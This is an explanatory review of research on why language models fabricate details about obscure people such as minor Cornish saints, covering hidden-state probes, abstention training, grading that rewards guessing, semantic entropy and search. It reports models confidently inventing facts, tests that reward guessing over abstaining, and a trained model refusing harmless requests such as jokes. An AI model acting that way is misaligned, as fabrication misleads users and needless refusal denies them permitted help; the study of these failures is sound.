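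To test whether models do this, the researchers used the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could check whether a name had appeared in it. They took facts such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters and replaced the real names with invented ones of a similar kind. In a sample, the typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and the typical invented name appeared no more than twice.

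A probe on the last token of the name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best in layers just before the middle, close to where Ferrando and colleagues found their features. Another probe, placed just before the answer, could predict whether the model would give a specific or a general answer.

The models overwhelmingly gave specific answers, whether the name was real or invented. A specific birthplace has a good chance of being right for Allan Peiper, a real cyclist born in Victoria, but none can be right for an invented cyclist with an Australian-sounding name.

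The researchers then compared the probabilities that models gave to supplied answers, including general ones such as "a region in his country". Larger models gave a specific but wrong answer a higher probability than a correct general one, while the smallest favored the general answers. The tendency to favor specific answers grew when the prompt contained more background about the person. This may be a concern for saints, because people often include details of place and period when asking about them, and those details make a precise answer sound natural.

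However, these are base models, which imitate text. Few writers would put "was born in a region in his country", so the models should give the phrase a low probability even when it is true. The result shows that a familiarity signal doesn't produce caution by itself, but it doesn't show that the signal would have no effect on an assistant after post-training.

The probe may also have relied partly on how the names are spelled. In the Polish follow-up, a classifier that saw only sequences of letters distinguished real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.79. Brzezinka's probes did better in the largest models, at 0.86 to 0.93, but part of any such score could come from spelling.

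### Saints and current models

None of these studies tested saints or compared well-known historical figures with obscure ones. The Polish tests include famous names such as Chopin and the poet Adam Mickiewicz, but the first study's counts of refusals and correct answers cover only athletes. Kazei included history questions, but "obscure" there describes how hard the answer is to recall, not how little text exists about a person.

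These studies also leave out most frontier models. Reading hidden states requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers mostly study open models, and the largest one here has 14 billion parameters. The only commercial assistant studied is Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Anthropic has since released much more capable models. The newer models may recognise more names, which could help them recall facts but could also switch off a default refusal more often.

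Saints' names could make the signal misleading. Many saints share a name with a town or another saint, so a model might recognise the name without having read anything about the person. The athletes and invented Polish people in these tests mostly had distinctive full names, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

The labelling would also need to leave out details that a model could guess from the genre. Under Ferrando and colleagues' rule, an abbot would count as known if a model correctly guessed two details about him, that he was nobly born and that he healed the sick.

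## Does the signal show thin knowledge, or only an unfamiliar name?

A model has often read a little about a minor saint, perhaps his name, his region and the name of a companion. It may then name the companion correctly but have to guess the saint's feast day. A familiarity signal that only separated famous names from invented ones wouldn't show which of these answers to trust. To do that, the signal would have to track how often the model's statements about an entity are correct.

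Many probes can't distinguish thin knowledge from an unfamiliar name because of how researchers labelled the training examples. Srinivas and colleagues labelled each name as real or invented, so a high score suggests that the model has seen the name, whether in one sentence or a thousand. Their probe did worst on names from questions about where people were born or died, possibly because some of the invented names occurred in the model's training text.

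### Estimating knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used labels that measure knowledge more directly. They wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each of nearly 3,500 entities from PopQA. Each entity's label was the share of its questions that the model answered correctly, so a saint would get 0.4 if the model answered two out of five correctly.

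They then put each name into the phrase "This document describes" and read the hidden states at its last token, in three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled and averaged these into one vector, *z*, and fitted a probe of the form

estimate = *σ*(*θ* · *z*)

where *θ* is a list of weights and *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The test used entities that the probe had not seen.

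Across six models, the estimate correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, so it accounted for between a third and a half of the variation. No estimate could have accounted for all of it, because five questions measure knowledge only roughly. Page views correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at 0.25 to 0.32.

A similar probe predicted the share of correct claims in the biographies from Min and colleagues' test, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. Its advantage over fame, measured by page views, is less certain here. When Gottesman and Geva replaced the raw page views with their logarithm and applied a threshold, the correlation for one model, Vicuna 13B, rose to 0.65, against 0.66 for the probe. The probe predicted accuracy better in their other comparisons.

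To see whether the estimate responds to learning, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one at a time. On average, the estimate for the entity rose by 0.18 and accuracy by 0.16. But these paragraphs both repeat the name and supply facts. Fine-tuning another copy on text that repeated the name but gave no facts about the entity would have shown how much of the rise came from familiarity with the name alone.

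The fine-tuning also made the model less accurate on questions about other entities, but barely changed the estimates for them. For 85 of these entities, accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, while the average estimate went from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva then copied the hidden states for the name from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers in between, and accuracy returned to about its old level. The model still had the facts, but its later layers no longer produced them. An estimate from the middle of a model can therefore stay high while the answers get worse.

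Part of the estimate may reflect what kind of thing a name refers to. In one version of the probe, the researchers converted the hidden states into the words they make more likely. Names whose hidden states promoted "Senator", "Players" or "Movie" tended to get high estimates, and the models did know more than average about a sample of them. A probe could do fairly well just by learning that a model knows a lot about politicians and films. With few saints among its training examples, its estimate for a saint might depend mostly on what sort of name he has.

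The probe also tends to overestimate a model's knowledge of the entities it knows least about. Any imperfect predictor that minimises squared error is likely to do this, because keeping its predictions close to the average reduces its error. Someone relying on the probe would therefore tend to trust the model too much about an obscure saint.

A single number per entity also can't show which facts a model knows. Gottesman and Geva note that we can't tell from an estimate of 55% for Napoleon whether the model can name his military academy. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that, on 557 questions about entities such as universities, museums and bridges, models usually did better on names than on founding years. Greater prominence helped much more with names than with years, perhaps because each fact needs enough mentions of its own. Founding years are more like saints' feast days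 than capital cities are, and models gave wrong answers to as many as 37–47% of the questions about years, compared with under 1% of those about capitals.

### Facts that a model holds but doesn't state

A fabricated answer doesn't prove that the right one is missing from the model's weights. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model has but doesn't express. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities, including its verdict when asked whether an answer was true, with scores from a probe on its hidden states.

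One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") was paired with each of four wrong ones, giving eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B was more likely to write the correct answer than the wrong one in three of the pairs, and when asked to judge answers true or false, it rated the correct one higher in five. The probe rated the correct answer higher in all eight.

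In the full test, three models each answered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, 1,000 times per question. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score from output probabilities, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 7% of questions, a model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones.

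Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, so a probe probably couldn't turn most fabrications into correct answers. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models using only their answers, so they could include frontier models. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, typically about 100 words. To count the fact as known, they also required the model to answer four direct questions about it correctly. Two of these reversed the usual direction, such as asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

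GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Rare facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be encoded but much less likely to be known. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

A frontier model might therefore continue a passage from the Life of Mewan correctly and still fabricate when asked about the same event, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite a biography but not answer questions about it. However, the high encoding rates apply to facts in Wikipedia, which other websites copy widely, so they are weak evidence about a fact that appears only in a parish pamphlet.

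### Errors that look like recall

A model's hidden states can show that it is recalling something about a person even when its answer is wrong. Barack Obama's name often appears with Chicago, so a model may name Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination, because it comes from a strong but misleading link with the name. An unassociated hallucination has no such link, as when a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland.

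They asked two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they ran each question again while blocking attention to the person's name, so that the model could no longer copy information from it to the place where the answer begins. If the answer had depended on the name, the probabilities for the next token should change a lot.

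They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities of token *i* with and without access to the name, and *mᵢ* is their average, then

*JS* = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

The divergence is 0 when nothing changes and 1 when the two sets of likely tokens don't overlap. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking the name lowers the probability of one from 90% to 10%, the divergence is about 0.53. A drop from 50% to 40% gives a divergence of only about 0.007.

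Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They classed a wrong answer above it as associated and any other wrong answer as unassociated. Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. The mix depended heavily on how many page views the person had:

| Llama's answers | Least popular group | Most popular group |
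|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Errors strongly linked to the person's name made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. So most errors had no such link, even for famous people.

The researchers then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC scores:

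| Signal | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Mistral | Associated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

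Every signal detected unassociated errors fairly well, but none reliably detected associated ones. For Llama, page views detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did. A detector could therefore catch many of these errors by flagging every statement about an obscure person, but it would also reject the few true statements about a saint.

The hidden states just before the answer suggest why unassociated errors are easier to detect. When a model retrieves little about the person, these states stay similar across questions because they mostly reflect the questions' shared wording. For correct answers and associated errors, information about the individual makes the states differ.

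This also affects training a model to refuse. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously got right. Another copy, trained to refuse questions that had produced associated errors, refused only 33% of new ones of that kind.

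Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the researchers selected them. An error counted as associated only if it relied on the name more than the average correct answer did. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their attention results unsurprising. They also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token. This changed the output a lot for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors, so the resemblance isn't limited to the measure they used to sort the errors.

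The threshold still splits a gradual difference into two groups. Some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so an error labeled "unassociated" may rely on the name as much as many correct answers do. This matters for people a model has learned only a little about.

### A half-known saint

Cheang and colleagues didn't test saints, so we can only infer how their categories apply to one. Suppose a model has learned three things about a Breton abbot: he was a pupil of Samson, he founded a monastery, and a Cornish village shares his name. It then gives these answers, none of which has a source.

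| Question | Answer | What probably produces it | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who baptised him? | Samson | A person linked with his name | Associated |
| Where was he born? | The Cornish village | A place that shares his name | Associated |
| When is his feast? | 9 March | A guess among many dates | Unassociated |
| Who were his parents? | Breton nobles | The usual pattern for a founder | Unclear |

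Even if the model recognised the saint, most of the dates and family names it fabricated would probably be unassociated, because it has none linked with him. The results for the least popular group support this. A probe would have a reasonable chance of flagging these answers. Fabrications built from the two or three things the model has learned would be harder to detect, and harder for readers to doubt, since Samson does belong in the story.

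The claim about noble parents doesn't fit either category well. Cheang and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess, and found that for unassociated errors the model spread its probability over many answers. But a model can put high probability on a stock detail without having learned anything about this abbot, so their scores of 0.86 to 0.93 may not apply to details that are standard in the genre.

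Blocking attention to the name could also misclassify a detail such as noble parents. If the name is "Saint" followed by something Breton, hiding it removes clues to the genre and region as well as to the individual. The answer might then change sharply, and the method would count it as an associated error. Researchers could avoid this by replacing the name with that of an invented Breton saint. If the model still gave noble parents, the answer would have come from the type of name.

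### What a probe can show

A model has useful self-knowledge about a saint only if it has information about which of its answers are reliable and uses that information when it responds. A probe that scores well supports only part of this, and each further claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The hidden states contain information about correctness | The probe works on people outside its training set |
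| This goes beyond what the question and answer reveal | The probe beats predictions made from those alone |
| It concerns the fact as well as the person | The probe separates right from wrong answers about the same person |
| The model uses it | Changing the hidden states in that direction changes whether it answers |

Kazei compared his probes with a baseline that used features of the question, such as its words, length, subject area and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states improved predictions of an answer's correctness by only 2.4 percentage points. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. Neither difference was larger than the variation between test runs. The hidden states did help predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, adding 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B.

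The result was different for Llama 3.2 3B, whose hidden states improved predictions of correctness on PopQA by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen. Most of this improvement remained when Kazei left out refusals. When he trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on others, they kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. A larger Qwen model did about as badly as the small one, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from Llama's post-training, in which the developers taught the model to refuse questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly.

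But the baselines didn't include how famous the person was, and PopQA deliberately mixes famous and obscure subjects. The probe on Llama may have detected that the name was familiar, which would predict correctness without showing which facts about the person the model has. Comparing the probe's accuracy across several questions about the same person would help settle this.

The text of an answer can also help show whether it is wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write the conclusions of logical arguments. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under strict grading. The features worked well because the models often failed by writing fragments.

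This criticism is much less serious for short answers about saints. A wrong feast day has the same form as the right one, so you can't tell them apart by length or format. Length might matter in a full biography, though.

Villuri and colleagues also found that a model's output probabilities can contain most of the information a probe finds in its hidden states. When they asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions was valid, it answered yes every time, although half weren't. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, while the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with a score of 0.89. Changing the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

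In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared the order of answers to the same question. A badly placed cut-off can't explain their results, because it doesn't affect the order, and familiarity with the person can't by itself favour the right answer. This makes the results better evidence of information about particular facts than those of a probe that compares famous people with obscure ones. But the probe chose among answers that the researchers supplied, which is easier than judging a single answer on its own.

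Hidden states add still less when the baseline combines several output signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) had two models produce catalogue numbers for computer security weaknesses and attack techniques, then tried to detect numbers that don't exist. Their baseline combined the question, the answer, the answer's probability and its agreement with repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by at most 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was about 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for the other, though the second gain fell to 0.04 when the baseline included more of the model's response.

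The gain on catalogue numbers was bound to be small because there was little left to predict. For one model, the number alone identified errors with an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same numbers could appear in the training and test sets. This shortcut wouldn't work for feast days, because 28 June is right for Austol and wrong for most other saints.

Kim and colleagues give some reason to keep using hidden states. They compared ways of detecting errors that persist however someone rephrases the question. Methods that use hidden states did best, and methods that look for expressions of doubt did worst, because these answers contain none. Cheang and colleagues' results for associated errors agree, with the best probe scoring 0.69 and the probability of the answer doing no better than chance. A score of 0.69 is still too low to rely on for a single claim.

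Finding information in a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models for a one-word answer about whether a picture contained a certain object. Probes on the hidden states could identify the colours of other objects in the picture, even though those colours had no bearing on the answer. Similarly, a probe may find a sign of doubt about a feast day even when that sign has no effect on what the model writes.

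Kazei changed what Qwen writes by steering it along a refusal direction. Three methods of finding that direction gave results 50–81 degrees apart, and steering worked with all of them. Another probe separated refusals from wrong answers just as accurately, but steering with it had only half as much effect, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much a direction influences the model. Steering along the direction that best predicted correct answers had no comparable effect, and the few answers that changed did so whichever way he steered.

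## Why does the model answer anyway, and what makes it stop?

A model may give a saint a birthplace even though its hidden states can contain a usable sign that it has learned little about him. This comes partly from pretraining, because a base model that imitates its training text well must sometimes guess at facts the text leaves out. Post-training could teach the model to abstain, and small experiments show that rewarding abstention works. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

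### What a guess is worth

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. A random guess at a saint's feast day earns only about 0.003 points on average, but over 1,000 saints such guesses gain about three points, and the roughly 997 wrong answers lose none.

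Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing fabrications. The researchers think that adding more hallucination tests will achieve little while the main tests still reward guessing.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

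*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to two guesses about an unknown abbot, assuming that 80% of abbots in the texts are nobly born. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Expected score for guessing his feast day | Expected score for guessing noble birth |
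|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.99 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.97 | −1.00 |

As with the rewards Kang and colleagues used, a moderate penalty discourages the model from inventing a date but not from asserting noble birth. Asserting noble birth still raises the expected score unless the threshold is above 80%.

Some exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, including India's entrance test for engineering colleges. Kalai and colleagues want language-model tests to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question, so that the same model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains. Artificial Analysis' test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which in effect sets the threshold at 50%.

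The paper argues from incentives and reports no experiment showing that changing the popular tests changes how developers train. Models evaluated on the same tests also abstain at very different rates, so the tests can't be the only influence.

### More certain after post-training

Post-training can also make a model more certain of its wrong answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, before and after post-training. It used 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%.

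The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each. The post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. They also gave more correct confident answers, so some increase in errors was likely. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% to 11–26%.

Tülu 3, a series built from Llama 3.1 8B, shows where the increase happens, because its developers published the model from each stage of training. The models' answers stayed about the same length from stage to stage.

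| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After training on sample answers | 258 | 8% |
| After training on preferences | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 852 | 13% |

In preference training, developers take two answers to the same prompt and raise the probability of the better one relative to the other. If Δ is how far training has widened the gap between them, a common method minimises

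−ln *σ*(*β*Δ)

where *β* is a positive constant and *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no gap is ever wide enough. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model has no information about a fact, training can still widen the gap by making it more certain of an answer it has no basis for.

With a ceiling on the gap, Mistral-7B made 35% fewer confident errors than with the usual method after eight passes through the preference data, but only 2% fewer after one pass. The ceiling therefore helps mainly when training is long, and the model still made more than 1,500 confident errors with it.

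The researchers attribute most of the overall increase to changes in the models' weights rather than the chat format of the questions, but their counts only partly support this. When they removed the chat format, about half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in Llama 3 8B. Some of the study's tables are also inconsistent with each other, including on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. They all show a rise in confident errors, but the exact multiples are uncertain. The prompts asked only for a name, so the study doesn't show how often these models would have fabricated if free to decline.

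Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Many partly known people might fall in that range, but the range is too wide to show how common these errors are for the most obscure people.

After ten passes of preference training, probes on the middle and late layers of Mistral-7B still separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80. A model can therefore state a wrong answer with near certainty while its hidden states contain a fairly good sign of the error.

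### Do refusals fall on the right questions?

A model that often declines may still decline the wrong questions. Suppose it would answer 30 of 100 questions about saints correctly if it had to answer them all, but it declines 50. If it chooses those 50 at random, it loses about 15 correct answers and still gives about 35 false ones. If it declines only questions it would have got wrong, it keeps all 30 correct answers and gives 20 false ones.

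In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. They estimate it by letting the model refuse, then asking the refused questions again and requiring an answer.

Among the 16 models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, a model's developer predicted its index better than its size or accuracy did. Accuracy accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. The two Claude models scored highest.

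The researchers also gave five open models four instructions about how cautious to be. Across these instructions, the refusal rate typically varied by 39% of its average, but the index varied by only 9% of its average. Adding "say so if you don't know" to a question may therefore make a model refuse more often without making it better at choosing when to refuse.

The index doesn't compare questions about the same person, so a model could score well by refusing questions about everyone obscure.

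### Training only on facts the model can recall

If training on facts a model doesn't know teaches it to guess, removing those facts from the training examples should reduce guessing. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested this in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), using 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. They split each reply into claims, used another model to write five questions about each factual claim, and had the base model, Qwen3-4B, answer every question twice.

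The researchers kept a claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. The second model then rewrote the reply without the other claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the original replies and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages.

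| Result | Original replies | Rewritten replies |
|---|---|---|
| People the model declined to describe | 4 | 252 |
| Share of claims with support in Wikipedia | 36% | 56% |
| Total number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| True claims per biography, where both answered | 14.7 | 10.3 |
| False claims per biography, where both answered | 15.6 | 8.0 |

The new refusals were well placed. The first copy had described 248 of the 252 people, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. One of those 224 was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom it described as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show and competed in Eurovision. It was mostly right about only one of the 248, Brazil's president Lula.

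Another experiment gives causal evidence. It kept the same 302 refusals in three training sets but varied the share of claims in the other replies that the model could already recall. When the model could recall all of those claims, it later declined to describe 214 of the 500 people. It declined for 13 when it could recall half of them and for four when it could recall none. The refusals therefore had little effect when the other replies taught the model to state things it didn't know. This result comes from one small model, and the replies with fewer known claims also contained fewer claims overall.

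The method also made the model refuse some requests that need little knowledge. In a test of following instructions, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems. When the model did guess, its guesses were no more reliable than before.

Ordinary post-training can also increase refusals. The official OLMo 3 model declined to answer about nine of the 500 people after training on sample answers, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning, while the share of supported claims rose from 31% to 52%. This is compatible with the results for Tülu 3, since later training may make a model decline more often when it can and also make it more certain of the answers it does give.

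### Five methods on the same model

Other developers have tried rewarding accuracy directly, and their papers report large gains. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through ordinary post-training. The table shows the results on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that was hard even for leading models when it appeared.

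| Additional training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 95.1% |

No method significantly improved accuracy, and two made the model give far more false answers. FAITH's training examples were short answers to quiz questions, and training on them made the model answer every question.

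The methods did little for biographies either. Evidence supported 35% of the original model's claims. FAITH raised that share significantly once the researchers removed irrelevant claims, but it also shortened the biographies to about a sentence. The only other significant gain was FactGRPO's 0.017 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines accuracy with detail.

Such training can go wrong by rewarding irrelevant facts. FactGRPO gives credit for any claim that has evidence, with little regard for relevance, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained true statements that did not address the request. A biography of an obscure abbot, for example, could score well by including accurate remarks about Brittany.

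The methods may still work despite these results. Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, on one fairly small model, and gave FactGRPO a tenth of the published amount of training. But Becker and colleagues also tested the first stage of FLAME and found no improvement on biographies, with 34% of claims supported compared with 36% for ordinary training.

### Checking whether repeated answers agree

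A user who can't retrain a model can ask it the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues turn this into a score called semantic entropy. They sample ten answers and group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, if *qᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the score is

−Σ *qᵢ* ln *qᵢ*

Suppose a model has learned nothing about an abbot. If ten sampled answers give ten different feast days, their semantic entropy is 2.30. If he is nobly born in nine answers and a peasant in one, the entropy is only 0.33. The method would flag the feast day but might miss the noble birth, although the model has no source for either.

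Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. They split the biographies into 150 claims and, for each claim, generated questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. This test is small, but it is one of the few that try a remedy on lesser-known people.

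Semantic entropy misses consistent errors, and post-training may make them more common. Huang and colleagues report that its AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for post-trained ones. When they resampled confident errors, about 68% came back as the same wrong answer. But an answer with a 95% probability will usually recur, so these errors were the hardest for semantic entropy to detect. Less confident errors were at least five times as common in every post-trained model, and it may still detect many of those.

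### Flagging details as the model writes

A probe can flag a doubtful name or date while the model is still writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained one on long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for the people, places, dates and references in each answer and labeled each one as supported or not. The probe scores every token from its hidden state at a layer near the end of the network, and a name or date gets the highest score among its tokens.

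For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the model's weights. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers scored 0.71. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from a probe that can learn more complex patterns.

We can't conclude much about minor saints from either result. Obeso and colleagues asked for biographies of famous people and counted a detail as invented whenever Claude could not find enough information to decide. For an obscure saint, these labels would train the probe to flag true details that aren't online. When the researchers tested Claude on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, it also wrongly rejected about 16% of the unchanged details.

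The probe mainly targets names, dates and similar details. It could usefully flag an invented abbot's name, but it might miss "he was of noble birth and healed the sick", which contains no such details. It did sometimes respond to broader claims, though.

### Searching the web

An assistant that searches the web can answer from the passages it finds instead of from memory. This can help a lot with rare subjects, as it did for the small models tested on PopQA, but only if the search finds a good passage.

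That is less likely for an obscure person. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that search systems may themselves favour well-documented subjects, and that models have trouble reasoning about conflicting passages. According to *RPDR* (2026), programs that match questions to passages by meaning have tended to lag on questions about rare entities. A search for a saint who shares his name with a town and two other saints could easily return results for the wrong one.

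A failed search can also make abstention less reliable. Pan and colleagues found that five open models had an average Refusal Index of 0.48 when answering from memory, 0.32 on a test that included passages without the answer, and 0.24 on one with passages that contradicted each other. But one of the five, Mistral Large, refused about as well with unhelpful passages as from memory. Kalai and colleagues write that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

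Even a successful search may find only legend, such as the misplaced story of St Piran's drunken death. Finding the story on three sites doesn't confirm it, because all three repeat the same mistake. If a language model wrote one of the pages, the searching model could repeat its fabrication and cite the page as a source. A saint with only three pages may lack the better sources that could correct such a mistake for a saint with hundreds.

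### The cost of abstaining

A model that declines to answer whenever a name is unfamiliar will answer most questions about Joan of Arc and few about the saints of Cornish villages. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, half of the 500 people got no biography. For most of them this was a small loss, because their biographies would have been largely false. But a reader who gets no answer about a hermit may not be able to look elsewhere as easily as a reader asking about a famous person.

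Rejecting doubtful claims may work less well for people from smaller cultures, because confidence signals can be less reliable in languages with less training text. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had a model score the same true and false statements in eight languages. Their method separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.78 in English, but only 0.60 in Thai and 0.58 in Hindi. A rejection rule would therefore discard more true statements, or let through more false ones, in Hindi than in English.

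The Hindi scores were nevertheless better calibrated than the English ones, probably because they stayed close to 50%. When half the statements are true, such scores are accurate on average but don't help anyone tell which ones are true. The statements covered general topics, so this is only indirect evidence about questions on local history.

For many Cornish saints, the best answer is that no reliable record survives beyond a name and a place. This is different from "I don't know", because a model can give that answer only if it has read, or can find, a source such as Orme.

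### Checks for a historian

A historian can start by asking the model whether a saint is attested and in which source, because models tend to invent more when a question assumes that someone existed. A plain yes is weak evidence, since a model may also answer yes about people it doesn't recognise. A named source is more useful because the historian can look it up, though the model may have invented that too.

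The historian can next ask for arbitrary details, such as the feast day or the father's name, in several separate conversations. If the answers differ, the model is probably guessing. If they agree, they still need checking, because most of the confident errors in Huang and colleagues' study also recurred. For stock details such as noble birth, the historian can instead ask the same questions about an invented saint from the same region and see whether the same details come back.

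Asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor test of its answer. When Huang and colleagues had models review their own answers, one model built from Llama 3.1 kept only 1.9% of the correct ones, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong. In another model, the review removed only about 5% of confident errors.

If the saint's Life is available, it is safer to give the model the text and ask it to cite a chapter for each statement. Models often refuse less reliably when given a passage that lacks the answer, so the historian should include a question that the text doesn't answer. If the model answers that question anyway, its other answers may also contain details that aren't in the text.

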